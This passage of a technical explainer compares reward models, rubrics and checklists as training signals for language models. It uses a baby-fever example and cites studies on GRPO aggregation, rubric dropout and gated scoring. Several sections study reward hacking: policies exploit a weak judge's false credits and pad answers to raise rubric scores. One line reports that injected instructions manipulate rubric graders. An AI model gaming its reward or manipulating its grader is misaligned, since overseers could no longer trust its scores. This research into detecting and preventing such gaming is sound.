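| Built on Tulu, with Tulu's comparisons | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with other comparisons only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with deliberately reversed verdicts | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest test scores and were the best at picking from a fixed set of answers, where only the ranking matters. When used to train the policy, they barely improved it, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model. Among reward models built on Tulu with Tulu's own comparisons, one with a test score of 49.8 worked as well as one with 68.7. Accuracy did matter at the bottom of the range, where the reversed verdicts clearly harmed training.

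The experiment doesn't establish why the match matters so much. Possible reasons include low variance and the reward model's unfamiliarity with the policy's answers and prompts. Whatever the reason, the need for a match limits how far developers can reuse a reward model. Malik and colleagues advise them to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring model and train their own version instead of downloading the original.

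## Rubrics: what written criteria state and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning also requires a rubric's verdicts to be combined into a single number. Unlike with a reward model's score, a person can read and dispute the separate verdicts behind that number.

### One training step

Suppose the rubric for prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The reward that Gunjal and colleagues use, the share of the total weight that the answer earns, is then

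$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Here is the fever rubric applied to the paracetamol answer, the one that recommends feeds and a dose and suggests a doctor tomorrow:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence sends the baby to a professional now | 5 | No | 0 |
| No medicine dose | 5 | No | 0 |
| Every medical statement accurate | 4 | Yes | 4 |
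| No longer than 80 words | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Baby's age given as the reason for urgency | 3 | No | 0 |

The reward is 6/19, or 0.32. The accuracy verdict is debatable. A judge could count the advice to wait until tomorrow as a medical error, which would lower the reward to 2/19, or 0.11.

Gunjal and colleagues train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several of the policy's answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the $\Psi$ of the policy update. If three other answers earn 14, 14 and 10 points, the average is 11 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. The paracetamol answer gets −1.5, the 10-point answer −0.3 and the 14-point answers +0.9 each. The update makes both 14-point answers more likely, even if one of them lost its five points by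 giving a dose, because in a weighted sum the points earned on other criteria can offset that loss.

Unlike a reward model's score of 2.3, a rubric score of 0.32 is meaningful by itself, because it shows that the answer earned about a third of the available points. But GRPO discards this information. If every answer in the group scored lower by the same amount, each would get the same $\Psi$ as before.

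Some rubrics list faults and give them negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives an answer credit for avoiding such a fault, so "gives a dose" at −5 works exactly like "gives no dose" at 5. The sign has to match the wording. In a chemistry rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print, a line with a weight of −1 requires the answer not to make a certain mistake, which, taken literally, would penalise answers that comply. In their weighted-sum training runs, Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by wording such lines as requirements and giving them positive weights.

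### *Rubrics as Rewards* against its baselines

Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. In the simplest baseline, the judge gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They report that the best rubric method beat this baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best rubric method was only slightly better than a baseline in which the judge could see the reference answer. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked worse than writing a rubric for each.

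They also trained on a smaller set of HealthBench prompts and tested on others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the benefit evidently comes from the reference answer, whether the judge is given it directly or through a rubric. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the rubric-trained models had already been trained on that style of grading. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but that test doesn't grade with rubrics.

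In the best method in the main experiments, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. This avoids choosing numerical weights but leaves no record of which criteria the answer failed. In a separate test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about common mistakes left it at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that a language model may struggle to write useful criteria about mistakes because it has to anticipate how the policy will go wrong.

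### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats directly in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. To write checklists for 130,000 real user instructions, they had small models attempt each one and asked a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to list the ways an answer could fail. The larger model then scored pairs of answers from 0 to 100 on every item. When a short program could check an item, such as whether a word appears, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

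They did not use the weighted total as a reward for reinforcement learning. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation. For comparison, they had two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, choose the better answers, and also tried the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. Higher is better in every column:

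| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.9 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 78.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 78.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 77.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklists | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved all five scores. The three tests on the left measure whether a model follows explicit constraints, which are what a checklist extracted from the instruction contains. Skywork did better than the checklists on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The title is therefore too strong, but the results do support checklists for requirements that someone can state. The judge without a checklist is the most useful control because it used the same model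 and scoring method, and it did much worse.

In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a perfect translation and a jumble of several languages. When asked specifically whether the text was in Spanish and an accurate translation, it gave the perfect translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

The checklists were worse than the reward models at predicting which answer people prefer. On the safety part of a standard test, they identified the preferred answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the Skywork reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that the method is no substitute for safety training. The checklists came from users' instructions, so they can omit safety requirements that users don't state. For example, a parent who asks about a fever is unlikely to tell the model not to give doses.

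If the specifiers write a ban on giving doses into a rubric, a judge can apply it to answers unlike any that people have compared. The judge's verdicts on that criterion will then show when the policy starts breaking the ban.

### Quality that resists description

A rubric also draws judges' attention away from whatever it doesn't list and, as Chen and colleagues point out, in effect permits them to ignore it. Some missing criteria, such as "gives the parent a number to call", are easy to write once someone notices the gap. But experts also recognise qualities they find hard to put into words.

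In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. They had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write the answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored some answers with rubrics written by other legal experts, and compared others in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the judgments recovered the intended order of quality on every task. The comparisons reached 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150, and comparing took less than half as long as scoring.

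With only three levels per task, a single swap changes the rank correlation a lot. The gap is smaller for individual judgments, where the better answer won 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% under the rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, makes the more basic objection that the prompts raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, which suits judging by overall impression. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect that. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either, so some of the poor result may be specific to them. The study shows that expert-written criteria can miss differences that experts notice at once, but 0.150 is not a general estimate of how well rubrics work.

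### Does every fixed list miss something?

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, report a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria misses some true objective. The proof comes from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*. They treat the true reward $R$ and the criteria $c_1, \dots, c_n$ as functions of the prompt and the answer. For any finite set of criteria, they show that there is some $R$ that varies between answers and yet satisfies

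$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta} \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The left side is the average squared error of the best weighted sum of the criteria. The right side is the error from always guessing the average reward. So for this $R$, no choice of weights makes the rubric predict reward better than guessing the average.

We can treat functions as vectors that are perpendicular when they are uncorrelated. The $n$ criteria span at most $n$ dimensions, so if the space of possible rewards has more than $n$ dimensions (not counting constants), it contains a direction perpendicular to all the criteria. Any reward in that direction is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the criteria.

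Suppose a rubric has two lines, "the answer urges an immediate visit to a doctor" and "the child is under three months old". An answer is good when both are true or neither is, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the answers that urge an immediate visit are then good, and so are half of the answers about children under three months. Neither line is correlated with quality, and neither is any weighted sum of the two.

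The example also shows how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. The theorem applies only when every prompt has the same criteria, but a separate rubric for the ten-week-old could reward urgency. It also covers only weighted sums, and a judge who considered both lines together would get every case right. The theorem proves only that some missed reward exists, not that anyone holds it. Gupta and colleagues say they don't mean it to refute fixed criteria in practice. They also suggest that criteria generated for each task avoid the problem, but this is a conjecture with an informal argument.

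Chen and colleagues state the result more strongly, writing that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero, however carefully people design it. The proof contains no such probability. They also cite the theorem as a reason to prefer rubrics to reward models, but it applies to a simple reward model too, because that model's score, $w \cdot h(x,y)$, is also a weighted sum of a finite list of features. The theorem even applies to a rubric written for a single prompt, if the possible answers vary in more ways than the rubric has criteria. The practical questions are whether a rubric leaves out something its writers care about and whether training exploits the omission.

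### When the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways that training on a rubric can fail. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself is incomplete.

Researchers studying judge errors trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric. One run in each field used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges. Before training, 10.3% of the weak judge's medical verdicts gave credit that a majority of the panel did not, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge.

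Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started crediting and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These percentages cover only new credits, so they could rise partly because real improvements had run out, leaving mostly errors. But other measurements also show that the model was exploiting the weak judge. Its reward from that judge kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, whereas the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria under the weak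 judge.

The researchers had a language model sort 53,447 of these errors. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related claim or a mere mention of the right topic. In the fever task, the weak judge might see "ten weeks old" in an answer and credit it with giving the baby's age as the reason for urgency. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

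The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts, using a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of its 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge was only about four points behind on answers from other models, so a modest difference in average accuracy can matter a great deal once a policy trains against the judge. Answers can also contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. *SoK* reports that such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average.

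Asking a stronger panel to check every stage of training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

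The original medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt. Training with the weak judge never got the model above about 0.38 when it answered without the rubric. The model could follow most of the criteria when it could read them, but it learned much less from a reward that consisted only of a score for each answer.

### When the rubric is incomplete

To study the other failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared it with the same model before this training. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The same three models, judging without the rubric, preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

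| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric lines. Lines that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Lines that penalise faults, such as false statements or forbidden content, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble. A policy trained on such a rubric can therefore gain by adding material, and loses little if some of it is wrong or irrelevant.

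The trained model behaved as this account predicts. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its success rate on the criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for inclusion tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of these criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

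The researchers say that all this evidence is correlational. They didn't rebalance the rubrics and retrain, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. HealthBench offers a partial comparison, because 22.5% of its weight penalises faults. On its prompts, the same model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different prompts, and human experts wrote its rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria about common mistakes made no difference, which suggests that adding a few generated ones may not be enough.

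The judges "without the rubric" in effect had a short general rubric, which emphasised the faults the original rubrics neglected. Their prompt listed the five qualities in the table, with instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a response that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The comparison still shows that the medical rubrics left out things that matter, since few people would want longer answers with more errors. But the 78.4% figure partly reflects these instructions, and people judging without any guidance might have been more impressed by the longer answers.

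The fever rubric is less exposed to this problem than most. Three of its five lines, worth 11 of the 19 points, penalise faults: giving a dose, making an inaccurate statement and going over 80 words. A policy that padded its answers would soon lose the points for length.

### Rubric Dropout

A rubric normally applies the same criteria at every training step, so a policy that learns an easy way to satisfy one criterion keeps earning reward for it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

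They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy on separate medical and science tests. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing to 72%. These are the stronger judge's scores for an eight-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
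|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline and has little effect on the peak. The best science run with dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Developers who can run a stronger judge at regular intervals could get much of the same benefit by stopping training at the peak.

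Dropout works less well when several rubric lines cover nearly the same criterion. If three lines reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar lines as a group raises that to 50%, and this improved the results further in the experiments.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call an intuition rather than an established mechanism. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping criteria at random adds noise to the update without changing its average direction. The noise is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion, so training should reinforce narrow tricks less reliably than broad improvements.

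The same reasoning suggests that dropout has a drawback for constraints. If two answers differ only in that one gives a dose, only the line banning doses can make their scores differ. At the 50% setting, the five-line fever rubric would lose two lines per step, so the ban would be missing 40% of the time, and the answer with the dose could then earn full marks. Developers could avoid this by exempting constraints from dropout, but they would have to know which lines are constraints, and they can't tell that from the weights alone.

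## How adding up criteria turns constraints into trade-offs

An aggregation rule turns verdicts on separate criteria into one reward. The usual rule, a weighted sum, suits preferences, but it lets high scores on other criteria make up for breaking a constraint.

Suppose a longer fever rubric gives 5 points for the urgent referral and 1 point for each of nine minor tips, such as offering regular feeds. An answer with the referral and two tips earns 7 of the 14 points. An answer with all nine tips and no referral earns 9, so training favours it, even though a parent who followed it would keep the baby at home.

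The obvious fix is a heavier weight. For an answer with the referral always to beat one without it, the referral must be worth more than all nine tips together, so its weight has to exceed 9. At 10, the total is 19 and each tip contributes about 5% of the reward. If the ban on doses also gets a weight of 10, each tip drops to 3.4%. With 29 tips instead of nine, a single constraint needs a weight of at least 30, and each tip is worth under 2%. The tips then hardly affect training as long as some answers in a group have the referral and others don't. (Once every answer has it, GRPO's rescaling makes the tips count again.)

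Rubric writers rarely use weights this lopsided. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and common mistakes 0.9, so meeting two important criteria more than makes up for missing an essential one.

A criterion's written weight may also differ from its influence on the total score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. With these judges, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. Suppose the gap is 0.4 for the referral, which answers can phrase in many ways, and 0.9 for each tip. A referral with weight 10 then adds 4 points on average, while nine tips with weight 1 each add 8.1 in total. Rescaling every criterion to the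 same gap would remove this imbalance, but in the study it reduced the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's noise.

### *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how training on a weighted sum of criteria affects medical answers. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts whose rubrics had 20 to 30 lines. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under each question's detailed criteria, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. It measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether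 it states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

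The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points gained by paraphrasing alone. Adding an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the reward. The incentive to pad was therefore visible before any training.

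The size of the drop depends on which model judges. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65), and it measured a drop of 28 points. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of only 8 points. A third, GPT-5.6-luna, scored every model much lower but ranked them in nearly the same order. When the judges compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided cases and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

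### Is the sum to blame?

The trained answers were about four times as long as the originals, so length is an obvious suspect. The researchers varied the length limit, the weights and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and separately changed only how the same criteria were combined. These are the results for medicine:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
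|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, drift penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
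| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss even though the answers stayed long, so length alone can't explain the loss. The strong drift penalty did restore appropriateness, but mostly by preventing the model from learning much.

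The test of heavier weights is less conclusive. Even with triple weight on a critical criterion in a list of about thirty, meeting a few ordinary criteria can still make up for failing it. The earlier arithmetic suggests that the weight would have to be many times larger to prevent this.

Missing criteria also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to incomplete rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this explanation by adding one line to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The line carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. It raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The gain is unsurprising, because the line covers almost the same things the physicians' criteria check, but it shows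 that adding missing criteria and changing how criteria are combined each recover part of the loss.

The pattern also varies by subject. On a more general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, neither grouping the original criteria nor scoring them as one list recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria evidently mattered more there.

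### Imitation from the same source

The researchers also fine-tuned the same model to imitate answers released with the rubric dataset, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under the rubric. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, well above every model trained by reinforcement learning, and coverage was level with ProRubric's. Using a rubric therefore doesn't have to damage appropriateness, since these answers were selected with one. Picking the best of six finished answers probably gives a model much less opportunity to exploit the score than 300 steps of training against it. The quality of the answers may also depend heavily on the model that wrote them.

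Imitation lowered scores elsewhere. The fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a medical exam, and an eight-billion-parameter version lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, the science test.

The researchers also tried self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees the rubric acts as the teacher, and the model learns to answer the same way without seeing it. The model then scored 41.7 on appropriateness and 25.6 on coverage, both worse than before. The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because self-distillation had a much shorter limit on answer length during training.

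### Groups that must hold together

ProRubric replaces a long checklist with two to five groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde w_k$ be the total weight of the criteria in group $I_k$. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

A single failure makes the product zero, so a group earns either its full weight or nothing.

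Suppose the specifiers group the fever referral with four related tips, such as the number to call, and put the other five tips in a second group. The groups are worth 9 and 5 points, and an answer earns a group's points only if it includes everything in that group. An answer with all nine tips but no referral now earns 5 of 14 points instead of 9. But the answer with the referral and two tips, which used to earn 7, now earns nothing because it completes neither group.

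Grouping also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, and let $s_k$ be group $k$'s share of the total weight. For a criterion in group $k$, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to $p_i$ is

$$s_k \prod_{j \in I_k,\ j \ne i} p_j.$$

Under a weighted sum, this derivative is just the criterion's share of the total weight. In a group, it depends on how likely the other members are to hold. If the policy currently includes the referral 10% of the time and each tip 90% of the time, the derivatives are:

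| Criterion | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Tip in the referral's group | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Tip in the other group | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Within the first group, the incentive shifts towards adding the missing referral. But each tip in the other group now counts for more, because leaving one out loses all five points. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can earn the second group's points while neglecting the first.

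In ProRubric, a generator model groups the criteria before training and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, and an answer that meets this condition earns no points for the group, however good the rest of it is. In one example, about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. It also fails if it omits advice about not eating or drinking, even if it sends the patient to hospital at once. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%.

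In the editing test, grouping removed the points for merely naming an item, and the failure clauses lowered the score by 5.8 points for an unwarranted test. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2. ProRubric therefore discourages padding but doesn't reliably ensure that a response keeps the most important decision.

### Results and the remaining gap

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and improved coverage. With the larger model, ProRubric scored 45.8 and the weighted sum scored 29.5. On seven benchmarks across medicine, science, writing and dialogue, the smaller model averaged 46.9 with ProRubric and 45.6 with the weighted sum. The ProRubric model answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters and met both physicians' criteria.

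Its appropriateness of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute the gap to still adding scores across groups, which rewards extra material. Combining ProRubric with the milder drift penalty of 0.01 gave a better balance than either alone, with an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5.

The groups did not need to be strict. A version that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale scored 36.3, and removing most of the failure clauses gave 34.5. Both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and then adds up the results.

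### What strict scoring costs

Putting every criterion into one group removes all trade-offs. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this, appropriateness was 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. In about two-thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer earned the same reward, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

Strict scoring also magnifies errors. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, point out that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, only about 60% of correct answers pass all ten ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). They tested this on answers that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their source texts:

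| How the judge decided | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three checks, all must pass | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten checks, all must pass | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Many of the wrongly failed answers drew a modest inference from several passages, which the annotators accepted but the checks didn't allow. With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for breaking a constraint by scoring well elsewhere. All-or-nothing scoring prevents this, but it also fails answers for missing criteria that were only preferences. In a separate test on security reports, six carefully written checks passed 95.8% of correct reports and caught every flaw, while twelve generated checks passed only 4.2% of correct reports, mostly because they required content the task didn't call for. Allowing one failed check raised the pass rate under another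 generated rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%, but for the fever assistant, the one allowed failure could be the missing referral.

Rewarding a response only if it meets every criterion works better when the user has asked for all of them. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for training models to follow complex instructions. Rewarding only complete success gave a score of 58.1, rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6, and averaging the two rewards gave 55.7. The benchmark emphasises meeting every criterion, which favours the strict reward.

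### Gates for the constraints alone

Developers can also make only some criteria strict. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, label criteria as essential or additional in tasks that involve images. The reward is the usual weighted sum, but drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In the fever example, an answer without the referral would earn nothing, while one with the referral and two tips would still earn 7 of 14. This method comes closest to what the specifiers mean by a constraint.

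A gate depends heavily on the judge's accuracy, because one wrong verdict can reduce an answer's reward to zero. Yu and colleagues' judge was right on 95.0% of criteria, but with about three criteria per answer, it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. A gate also gives GRPO no training signal when every sampled answer fails, because all the rewards are zero.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that hard gates can do worse than no gates. They marked which criteria depend on others, so that, for instance, credit for using evidence depends on getting the facts right. Averaged over medical, writing and legal tests, a plain sum scored 66.4 and hard gates scored 64.0. Their softer rule, which scored 72.6, reduces the credit for a dependent criterion in proportion to the judge's doubt about its prerequisite. With one prerequisite, the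 adjusted score is

$$\hat q = p\,\big(q + (1-q)\lambda\big),$$

where $p$ is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, $q$ is its confidence that the prerequisite holds, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. For a strong prerequisite, they set $\lambda = 0.2$.

If every fever tip depends on the referral in this way, nine tips without it are worth 1.8 points instead of 9, so they can't make up for leaving it out. If the referral is there but worded so indirectly that the judge is only 40% confident, the tips keep 52% of their value, whereas a hard gate set at 50% would remove all of it. In human-labelled cases, the soft rule kept 65% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 23% for hard gates. The method requires a person or a model to identify the dependencies correctly. Simply writing each prerequisite into the dependent criterion and keeping the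 plain sum raised the average from 66.4 to 69.9.

### Partial credit

A developer can also score each criterion strictly. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose judge at first rated each criterion "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Strong judges agreed least about "partially satisfied", both with one another and with human experts. StepFun therefore gave no credit for partly meeting a desirable criterion and the full penalty for partly committing a fault, which prevents the policy from earning partial credit for vague attempts. But the verdicts still go into a weighted sum, so an answer that completely fails the referral criterion can make up the points on other criteria.

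*ResearchRubrics* (2025) likewise found that agreement between people and judges rose by about 20 percentage points when they used two categories instead of three. Some of that rise is expected, since two categories offer fewer ways to disagree. *Autorubric* (2026) recommends yes-or-no verdicts for thresholds and graded ones for qualities that come in degrees. On that advice, "gives no dose" should be a yes-or-no criterion, and a calm tone should be graded on a scale.

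### One score for the whole list

The best method in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments was a single overall score from a judge that reads all the criteria. This method also did well in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where it matched ProRubric in medicine without any rewriting. With the larger model it reached 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8. Asgari and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they gave the judge their ten faithfulness checks as one paragraph. The judge passed 75.0% of faithful answers instead of 41.2%, apparently because one borderline inference no longer made an otherwise faithful answer fail.

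An overall judgment helps most when the individual criteria don't reliably measure quality. An overall judgment made almost no difference with the six well-written security checks. Correct reports passed 97.9% of the time when the checks were written as a paragraph and 95.8% when they were written as a list. Without any checks, one judge passed every report that had missed a security problem, because it had not been told to look for omissions. Viswanathan and colleagues' judge had also done much worse without a checklist.

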